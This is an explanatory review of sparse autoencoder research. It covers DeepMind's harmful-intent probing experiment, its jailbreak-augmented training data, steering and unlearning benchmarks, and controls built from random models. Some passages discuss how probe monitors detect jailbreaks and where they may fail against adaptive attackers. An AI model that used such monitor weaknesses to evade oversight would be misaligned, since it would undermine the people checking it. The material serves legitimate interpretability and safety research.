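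Smith and colleagues would have taken it as a good sign even if SAEs had only come close to a well-built baseline, as long as they worked in a clearly different way. They also thought that if SAEs failed, the experiment would at least give researchers a test for future SAEs. The unlearning test in SAEBench, for example, had started as an experiment in which SAEs did badly.

### The prediction

The team looked for a task that had measurable results, mattered to other people and gave SAEs a reasonable chance of an advantage. It chose to train a classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then test it on prompts of a different kind from those in the training set. People who monitor chat models face this problem because users keep inventing new jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that the model complies when it should refuse.

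The competing classifiers differ in what they can see. A dense probe, meaning an ordinary linear probe on the whole activation x, gives every number in x a weight. A k-sparse probe gives weights to only k of the SAE's latents, whose strengths are f₁ to fₖ:

dense probe: score = w·x + b

k-sparse probe: score = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₖfₖ + b

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn from its training data. Noise is a pattern that holds by chance in the training examples but not in new samples. A spurious correlation, like the one between gender and profession in the SAEBench test, holds for all data of the same kind as the training data but fails elsewhere. The true signal holds everywhere. With enough data a probe learns to ignore noise, so its performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts depends mostly on whether it has relied on the true signal or on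 spurious correlations.

Smith and colleagues expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and phrasing typical of people who want to cause harm. If the SAE had a latent or a small group of latents for each of these, a probe limited to a few latents would have to choose the most important ones. A dense probe, with thousands of weights, could add up many faint clues, including misleading ones. The team did not expect the SAE to do better on familiar prompts, because SAEs, unlike linear probes, are trained without labels.

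### How the experiment worked

For training, the team took harmful requests from HarmBench and ordinary ones from Alpaca, both public collections. The out-of-distribution prompts came from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests; a benchmark of innocent prompts that sound toxic; and an internal DeepMind set of chat data.

The label recorded whether the user wanted something harmful, regardless of whether the model complied. To make the task harder, Smith and colleagues put some harmful requests into jailbreaks. Most of these used role-play, and one used a string of characters that an algorithm had optimized to break the model's defenses. They also made harmless prompts by keeping the text of some harmful requests and asking the model to do something innocent with it, such as a counting or vocabulary exercise. A probe that relied only on alarming words would misclassify these prompts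 as harmful.

Two of the jailbreaks and two of the harmless rewordings appeared only in the OOD set. Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it trained on the weaker ones, which made the final test harder. The team used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 new prompts of the same kind for validation, and 3,850 prompts in the OOD set.

All the probes read the residual stream at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where results were most reliable. Taking the highest value across all of a prompt's tokens generally worked best, but reading only the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suggested that the model collects information about the request at that marker.

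Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had trained on its activations for ordinary training text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own replies. After disappointing early results, the DeepMind team suspected that these SAEs had never learned concepts specific to chat. It trained new SAEs entirely on chat data and also fine-tuned existing ones by training them a little further on such data. Both methods improved the results by about the same amount, so the team used the fine-tuned SAEs, which took less compute to train, for most comparisons.

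### Results

Smith and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) define this as the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two harmful prompts scores of 9 and 4, and two harmless prompts scores of 5 and 1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

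| | Training | Validation | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the dense probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
| Loss if the probe sees only Gemma Scope's reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss if it sees only a fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The dense probe was almost perfect, even on jailbreaks that were not in its training data. This surprised the team nearly as much as how poorly the SAEs did, because harmful intent seems complicated to detect with one weighted sum.

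Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training prompts, although the best latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the dense probe in some cases. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, and with about 20, the sparse probe fitted the training set and did nearly perfectly on validation prompts. However, it did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the OOD prompts. This contradicted the prediction that using only a few latents would lower accuracy somewhat on familiar prompts but raise it on unfamiliar ones.

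The team got similar results whether it picked the latents whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless prompts or selected them using a regression with a sparsity penalty. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

The lower two rows of the table come from a different experiment, in which a linear probe read the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. This probe had no limit on the number of latents, so any loss must come from what the SAE leaves out. If e is the reconstruction error, the dense probe's score splits into two parts:

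w·x + b = w·x̂ + w·e + b

A probe on the reconstruction cannot use w·e. In the worked example, the SAE with one active latent reconstructed (3, 1) as (3, 0), so a probe that reads the second number gets 1 from the original and 0 from the reconstruction. To stay sparse, an SAE may drop information that a later task needs.

On familiar prompts the loss was tiny, presumably because many clues point to the right answer and the SAE kept enough of them. On OOD prompts it was 0.048. If this loss is in AUROC, like the rest of the results, the share of pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt that were ranked in the wrong order rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20. Fine-tuning reduced the loss only to 0.039. So fine-tuned SAEs still discarded most of the information that was lost before fine-tuning, and their better results with single latents may have come mainly from collecting the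 information they kept into fewer latents.

### Four explanations

Smith and colleagues proposed four explanations for the failure and thought several were probably true at once. Some count more against SAEs as a method than others.

| Possible explanation | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts, so even a perfect SAE would not help | Either SAEs have a basic flaw, or harmful intent is a vague idea that depends on who labels the prompts |
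| The SAE did not learn the relevant concepts cleanly | SAEs need better training |
| The SAE has no latents for some of the important directions | SAEs need better training |
| The SAE has latents for misleading clues as well as real ones, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones | SAE probes could work if someone removed the misleading latents |

The results help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Smith and colleagues noted that it would be surprising for a linear probe to generalize so well from one collection of prompts to others if harmful intent were just a matter of the labelers' opinions. The test on reconstructions is direct evidence that information is missing from them. The gains from fine-tuning suggest that the original SAEs also represented the concept untidily, which better training might fix.

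Two of the team's attempts to improve the SAE's training had no clear effect on the probe results. In one, the team added the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data. In the other, it reset some of the SAE's latents to random values before fine-tuning, in case all the existing ones were already in use. Smith and colleagues found the lack of effect curious and thought their setup might be too noisy to show small improvements.

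DeepMind's researchers were also cautious about removing misleading latents, because they had already done much the same thing by cleaning the data. Kantamneni and colleagues tried removing suspect latents in a parallel study, with mixed results.

The first explanation is the most serious for SAEs, because people who monitor models care about ideas like harmful intent, deception and sabotage. If a good SAE would not isolate these, improving SAEs would not help much with monitoring. The experiment doesn't settle this. The SAEs DeepMind had in early 2025 did not provide a small set of latents that worked as well as a probe, but a much better SAE might. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. This weakens the test somewhat, because it relied on good SAEs having an advantage there.

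### The question-mark latent

The SAEs helped the team find problems in its data before the final comparison. In an early version of the experiment, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the prompts and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. A classifier could have scored well on this data by treating every question as harmless. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and made the two collections more alike before training the final probes.

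The problem with question marks would have been harder to spot from the weights of a dense probe, which are thousands of numbers, than from a latent, which comes with example texts that people can read. Smith and colleagues were not sure they would have noticed it using only linear probes, unless they had read through the prompts by hand. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by running a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the passages with the highest scores, so the SAE was a convenient way to find the mistake but probably not the only one.

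In the main result, the dense probe that beat the SAEs had trained on data that an SAE had helped to clean. Without the cleaning, it would presumably have learned the difference in punctuation and done worse on new prompts. Smith and colleagues said that this put SAEs at a slight disadvantage. The comparison is still fair because the sparse probes trained on the same clean data, but it does not show how a team that had never used an SAE would have done.

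Because the flaw was in the prompts rather than the model, someone who wants to train a probe on a large model with no SAEs could look for such flaws by running the same prompts through Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope.

### How far the result carries

The dense probe scored 0.999, so the test could show that an SAE probe was worse but not that it was noticeably better. A harder task, on which the dense probe made frequent mistakes, would have been a better test of the team's original prediction. However, the team had said in advance that coming close would be enough, and Nanda later commented on the report that it was the size of the gap that looked bad for SAEs.

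The dense probe's success may also depend on how carefully the team prepared its data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven chat models, using Alpaca and one of two public collections of harmful prompts. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not used in training.

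To find out why, Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts to keep their form but make their content harmless, such as by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. The classifiers still called most of these prompts harmful. When a language model then rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy rose again, to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had mostly learned how the prompts in each collection were phrased. They also reacted to alarming words, and wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of a set of safe prompts, such as one asking how to kill a Python process, which is a computing task.

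The question-mark latent had exposed the same kind of fault. Smith and colleagues had evened out the formatting and included harmless prompts built around harmful text in their training data, so neither phrasing nor vocabulary revealed which prompts were harmful. That probably explains much of the difference.

The choice of measure may explain some of the rest. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off above which a prompt counts as harmful. Suppose the cut-off is 5 and all the scores drop by 4 on a new kind of data, so that harmful prompts score 4 and harmless ones score −2. The AUROC is still 1, but the classifier misses every harmful prompt. An AUROC of 0.999 therefore shows that a probe can find the information in the activations, but using the probe to flag harmful prompts would still require a cut-off that works on new prompts.

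Smith and colleagues expected that linear probes could already monitor advanced models with little compute, and later work supports this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested probes for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a set of jailbreaks, the probes were about as hard to fool as separate language models fine-tuned for the task. The paper estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor takes about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many. These probes were more elaborate than DeepMind's, with a special training loss, and they performed worse when they read fewer layers. The jailbreaks were also fixed in advance, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the probes would perform against attackers who adapt to them.

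*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict DeepMind's result. It compared a dense probe with a probe on a handful of latents that influence whether the model refuses a request, using Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained both probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on plainly worded harmful requests and on disguised ones that had got past the model's refusal. The probe on latents averaged 86% accuracy for Gemma and 75% for Llama, compared with 68% and 51% for the dense probe.

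Unlike DeepMind's labels, those used by Yeo and colleagues tracked the model's own behavior. A disguised harmful request was labeled "harmless" because the model had not refused it. The dense probe for Llama was only 3% accurate on these requests because it called 97% of them harmful. Those answers would have been correct under DeepMind's labels, so the two studies are compatible. A few well-chosen latents may be a good guide to how the model itself treats a request, while a dense probe is better at finding a category a person has defined. Yeo and colleagues also chose their latents by testing their effect on refusal, whereas DeepMind chose latents by how well they separated the labeled prompts.

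DeepMind's experiment covered one concept at one layer of one model, and Smith and colleagues said they could not confidently extend the result to all unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAE probes often did worse on shifted data, across eight other tasks. Their finding supports DeepMind's but is only partly independent, because they used the same layer of the base version of the same model, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies.

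Nine months later, Google DeepMind still thought that its prediction about sparse probes "by and large seems to have been false". It mentioned one exception, a study in which SAEs seemed better for building classifiers that detect personal data. Even in that study, the SAE did worse when all the text was in English.

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues called the probe results disheartening but said they did not justify a change of direction by themselves. They also based the decision on negative results from other groups, which had tested SAEs on probing, unlearning and steering. SAEs had clearly beaten a baseline in only a few cases, mostly on narrow or artificial tasks such as controlling whether a model writes regular expressions, a notation for searching text.

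Nanda made the same point in an exchange on X that Marks, who had worked on SAEBench, copied into the comments under the report. The decision rested on several failed attempts at practical tasks, the growing list of known faults such as feature absorption, and the difficulty of finding convincing uses. Nanda added that the team disagreed about how much weight the harmful-intent test deserved, and that it was awkward to announce a broad change of view alongside an experiment that was only one reason for it. Marks doubted that the experiment tested the central claims about SAEs.

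The decision was worded fairly narrowly. The team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research aimed at understanding and improving SAEs. This research had been its main work a year earlier. The team would keep SAEs in its toolkit, and its report explicitly rejected the idea that they were useless or that nobody should work on them. The report also did not argue against releasing more of them.

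Smith and colleagues were more pessimistic about the larger hope that, with some further work, SAEs would make models easy to understand. They thought SAEs and related methods such as transcoders were unlikely to transform the field any time soon, and might never do so. From this they speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". They argued that so much effort had made sense when SAEs might have improved nearly everything else in interpretability, but made less sense if SAEs were one useful tool among several. This is a judgment about how to divide people's time, and a single experiment could not settle it. They did not estimate how much effort was going into SAEs or how much would be right.

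The DeepMind team suggested that people who continued with SAEs spend less time on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks. They recommended projects that find the cause of a known fault, change the training to fix it and check that the fault has shrunk, and gave the Matryoshka design, which reduced absorption, as an example. They also wanted ways to train SAEs with less compute, even if quality fell somewhat, since a tool for rough exploration doesn't need to find the true concepts. The same report included an experimental penalty on latents that fire too often, which DeepMind later used in Gemma Scope 2.

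The team planned to study how models change during further training, and to examine models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason in writing before they answer. It might return to SAEs if someone made real progress on their main faults, or if it found a research direction that seemed important and practical enough.

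## Outside tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods and random controls

In March 2025, Google DeepMind cited negative results from other groups on probing, steering and unlearning. Some of the most influential tests in these areas used Gemma Scope, so much of the evidence against SAEs came from experiments on that release. Other studies checked whether SAEs would still score well on the usual tests if part of the system were random.

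### Probing 113 data sets

Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes to answer 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline ran on a front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma Scope on the base version of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. In Gemma, the probes used the last token's activation at layer 20, where the baselines did best.

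The SAE probes were k-sparse probes, usually using the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative training examples. The five baselines all used the original activation. They included logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), decision trees and a small neural network.

With 113 data sets and many SAEs, some SAE probe is bound to beat the baselines somewhere by luck. To guard against this, the researchers imagined someone who tries every available method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They called the collection of methods a "quiver of arrows" and tested whether adding SAE probes to it improved the score on separate test data.

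Suppose that on one data set, logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.92 on the validation data and 0.91 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.93 and 0.89. The user picks the SAE probe for its higher validation score, and the final score drops from 0.91 to 0.89. If the SAE probe were also better on the test data, the final score would rise. This comparison is fair because SAE probes can raise the final score without being the best method overall, as long as they are better on some data sets and the validation data show which ones.

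With plenty of balanced training data, the SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 data sets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more when the data were poor, for much the same reason that DeepMind had expected them to help on unfamiliar prompts. They tested the probes under four kinds of difficulty.

| Difficulty | What changed | Result |
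|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Imbalance | Positive examples made up 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels were wrong | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Test examples in another language or with altered names, for instance | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

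For label noise and distribution shift, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The quiver method would not have worked there because the validation data no longer resembled the test data.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent that seemed to represent living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Smith and colleagues had suggested that SAE probes might fail because they include misleading latents. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by having a language model rank the latents by relevance and dropping the least relevant. On two tasks, this raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. The main problem seems to have been that even the relevant latents fired on a narrower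 range of text than their descriptions suggested.

In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that classifiers built on SAE latents did slightly better than ordinary ones on one data set. The SAE classifiers used the highest value of each latent across all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on 60 of their data sets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

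But the baselines were still reading only the last token. To make the comparison fair, the researchers built a probe with two learned directions, q and v. The first sets how much weight each token gets, and the second scores the token:

score = a₁(x₁·v) + a₂(x₂·v) + … + aₙ(xₙ·v)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations of the n tokens, and the weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1 and are larger for tokens with a higher x·q. Adding this probe to the baselines reduced the SAE share of wins to 8.7%, so most of the apparent gain had come from using more tokens.

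In one success for SAEs, a latent for ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Three language models voted on a sample of 1,000 sentences and judged 25% of the labels to be wrong. Logistic regression could also expose the errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled sentences, presumably because logistic regression had learned from the faulty labels.

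Kantamneni and colleagues did not consider their study a wholesale critique of SAEs, noting that even a perfect set of latents might give probes only a slight advantage. They also tested eight SAE designs from different dates on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The overall finding has held up fairly well, except possibly for detecting personal data.

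### AxBench

Probing only reads a model's activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested steering, the source of the most famous SAE demonstrations. The group, mostly at Stanford, used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, partly because Gemma Scope had SAEs ready to use. For two layers of each model, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents.

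Each concept had 144 training examples, some containing the concept and some not. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the ones that contained it. The supervised methods used these examples to learn a direction or to change the tested model's weights. The basic SAE method used no examples and took the latent whose description had supplied the concept.

To score steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), whether it related to the instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

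score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but changing the 1 to a 0 reduces the score to 0, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Detecting concepts (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: instructions in plain words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
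| LoRA: fine-tuning a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

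Choosing the latent with labeled examples removed most of the SAEs' disadvantage at detecting concepts, which suggests that the descriptions were a bigger problem than the latents. But the chosen latents barely beat a classifier that counted words without using the model's internals.

Choosing latents that were better at detecting a concept did not improve steering. A latent that detects a concept well may do little to produce it. Similarly, linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs. The paper's subtitle, that "even simple baselines" outperform SAEs, is therefore accurate for prompting and for the difference in averages, but not for every simple method.

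A bad description of a latent hurts only the SAE method, so taking the concepts from the SAEs' own latents does not necessarily favor SAEs. If a description mentions baseball but the latent responds to scores in any sport, the other methods still learn about baseball from the examples, while the SAE method has to use the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAEs' poor results were partly due to Neuronpedia's descriptions, which often concerned single words and missed more abstract ideas.

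### Replies to AxBench

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, May 2025) argued that researchers were steering with the wrong latents. It distinguished latents that mainly respond to words in the input from latents that mainly affect the words the model produces. In Gemma Scope, early layers had more latents that responded to the input, late layers had more that affected the output, and few latents did both well.

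To find the useful ones, Arad and colleagues first calculated which 20 tokens each latent's direction most directly promotes. They then gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," and strongly activated the latent. The output score depends on whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions:

output score ≈ (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The score is near 1 if the model has become almost certain to produce that token. Calculating it takes one model run per latent and no labeled data. A latent for the word "primary" had a score close to zero, and at high strength it only made the model repeat "school". A latent for hair scored 0.81 and produced a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair.

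The researchers then repeated the AxBench steering test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents above a minimum output score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, original AxBench result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original AxBench result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

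This brings SAEs close to LoRA, but the table makes them look better than it should in two ways. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement appeared before any filtering. The repeat also used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the scores for LoRA and prompting came from the original study, so a more lenient judge would have raised only the SAE scores.

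The filter also removed concepts from the test. In a broader sample of Gemma Scope latents, even a much lower minimum of 0.01 excluded about 60%. The high score therefore measures how well the best latents steer, not how often a user will find a latent that works for a particular concept. LoRA and prompting, by contrast, were tested on every concept on the list.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B and found a similar benefit. They picked latents that greatly changed how confident the model was about its next token. On Gemma 2 9B, this raised the average steering score from 0.142 to 0.289, while picking latents by output score raised it to 0.255. On Gemma 2 2B, their method raised the average from 0.133 to 0.328. They tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group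 that steered best, which may have inflated the gains.

The researchers also found that more interpretable SAEs were only slightly better for steering. This is less encouraging for SAEs, because the main attraction of steering with one is that people can understand what they are changing. When the researchers compared pairs of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score steered better about 65% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Interpretability did not predict at all how much an SAE would gain from a better choice of latents.

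Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, addressed the remaining problem of bad descriptions by labeling Gemma Scope latents with tags that people had attached to their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For example, a latent that fired often in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom in others got the label "baseball". They dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

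With these labels, steering the chat version of Gemma 2 9B worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench on several of the forums. They also tested 100 random latents with their original Neuronpedia descriptions, and these scored about as poorly as in AxBench. A change in scoring is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, though it might explain the one Arad and colleagues found. Dropping the output-score requirement made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to come from better labels.

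However, Jørgensen and Hansen chose topics for which an SAE had a good latent, and topics like baseball are easier than many of the AxBench concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics than on AxBench's, and it still beat SAE steering. Jørgensen and Hansen considered prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, since chat models are trained extensively to follow instructions, but they did not recommend steering for products. They described steering as "controlled damage" to the model that can help researchers check whether a latent's label is right.

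By late 2026, it was fairly clear that AxBench had underestimated how well SAE latents can steer. Some latents come close to fine-tuning if researchers choose and label them carefully, but none of these replies showed SAEs matching prompting. How best to choose latents is still an open question. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) reported that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores was still not the best approach. It suggested also using related latents, because a wider SAE may have split the concept among them.

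Gemma Scope was essential to this debate because it let Wu and colleagues test SAEs on capable chat models without training their own, and it let their critics examine the same latents and show where the test had gone wrong. The drawback is that both sides relied heavily on one SAE design and one model family.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (October 2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove dangerous biology knowledge from the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B by suppressing the related latents. They measured success with questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

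Setting a biology latent to zero whenever it fired did not work, perhaps because other latents and the reconstruction error still carried some of the same information. Setting it to a negative value, which pushes the activation away from the concept, worked better. Doing this to a single latent could make the model fail some of the biology questions with very little effect on other subjects.

Unlearning more topics required intervening on several latents at once, which caused side effects at least as large as those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing fine-tuning method. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before they could compete. This was one of the earliest negative results for SAEs on a practical task, and the group included a member of the Gemma Scope team.

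Researchers have kept working on unlearning with SAEs since the 2024 result. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) proposed fixing latents at chosen values only under certain conditions. In September 2026, *Neuralyzing the Trace* used a contrastive type of SAE for selective unlearning, and in November *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* examined the effect of an SAE's width. The 2024 result is good evidence about the SAEs and interventions of the time, but it does not settle whether SAEs can work for unlearning.

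### SAEs on random language models

All of these tests measure whether SAEs are useful, but a more basic worry is that the usual quality metrics might not show whether an SAE has found anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training SAEs on language models with random weights.

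They used neither Gemma 2 nor Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope consists of finished SAEs for trained models, while this experiment needed new SAEs for random ones. The researchers worked with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs on several versions of each:

| Version | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary trained model | Everything |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | The list of numbers that represents each token at the start |
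| All weights random | A consistent, but random, list of numbers for each token |
| Weights from before training began | The model's real starting point |
| Trained model with new random input for every token | Trained weights, but no connection to the text |

They scored 100 latents from each SAE with a version of the usual readability test, in which a language model reads a latent's description and judges whether the latent fired on the marked words. In the 6.9B model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the version with meaningless input scored near chance. The random versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the one with meaningless input on measures such as reconstruction error.

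Even in a random model, which has learned nothing about language, an SAE can find latents that are very easy to describe, such as one that fires only on "serendipitous". This is possible because each word enters the model as a distinct list of numbers, and random layers do not necessarily scramble that information beyond recovery.

A high interpretability score therefore cannot, by itself, establish that a latent represents something the model learned. SAEs may still find nontrivial latents in trained models, however. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they mostly kept responding to one token or a few. The SAEs had picked up a real difference between the models that did not show up in the standard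 scores.

The result also depends on model size. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that interpretability scores differed between trained and random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues recommended that researchers routinely include random models as a control and develop measures of how abstract a latent is. An earlier version of their paper was titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", while the current title makes a narrower claim about the metrics.

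### Partly random SAEs

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did the reverse in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keeping the language model intact and making part of the SAE random. They trained their own SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B because Gemma Scope has no partly random versions to compare.

The first test used artificial data built from known directions. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. However, TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions, and JumpReLU, Matryoshka and a variant called BatchTopK recovered 7% to 9%, finding the common directions but missing nearly all the rare ones.

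This directly shows that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input fairly well without learning the right latents, and it applies to the design used in Gemma Scope. But the directions in the artificial data occurred independently, unlike concepts in language. The results also depended heavily on the setup. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none.

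The correct features of real activations aren't known, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. A frozen decoder keeps its initial random directions, while the encoder learns when each latent should fire. With a frozen encoder, the decoder learns the directions, but each latent's response pattern stays random except for its threshold. A soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions that can change only by a limited amount.

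The table gives their results for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. "Probing" refers to the k-sparse probing test from SAEBench, and "editing" refers to its RAVEL test.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
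| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The restricted SAEs came surprisingly close to the fully trained ones, especially at probing with one latent. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance, so a good score on that test means little. In one comparison of BatchTopK SAEs, average interpretability scores were also close, at 90% for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 70%.

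The strength of this evidence against SAEs depends largely on how random the soft-frozen decoder is. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a random direction has practically no chance of starting that close to any particular concept, and inferred that these SAEs can hardly be learning concept directions.

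That inference is too strong. If r is the random starting direction, the limit allows the SAE to learn

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to r. The latent then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u, which can be almost any concept direction. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. So a soft-frozen latent can point quite strongly toward a concept, and its encoder is free to learn as well. Even when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, it still allowed a similarity of about 0.31.

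The fully frozen versions are cleaner controls, but each freezes only half of the SAE. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn an encoder that detects concepts, and probing depends only on when latents fire. That probably explains why the frozen-decoder version did well at probing but poorly at editing, which also depends on the decoder's directions. None of the three controls is an entirely random SAE.

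The fully trained SAEs were also ahead more often than the paper's abstract suggests. They explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across layers, models and designs. They were significantly better at probing with one latent in 21 of those comparisons and at editing in 20. The test was uninformative in some of the remaining cases. For example, every JumpReLU version at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing.

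The study makes a good case against treating respectable scores on these benchmarks as proof that an SAE has found a model's real concepts. It gives much weaker evidence that trained SAEs are no better than random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest that anyone proposing a new design should show that it clearly beats the frozen versions. By that standard, most of the measurements the Gemma Scope team published in 2024 would have needed results from frozen versions for comparison.

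## Sparse autoencoders as a tool for finding unexpected concepts

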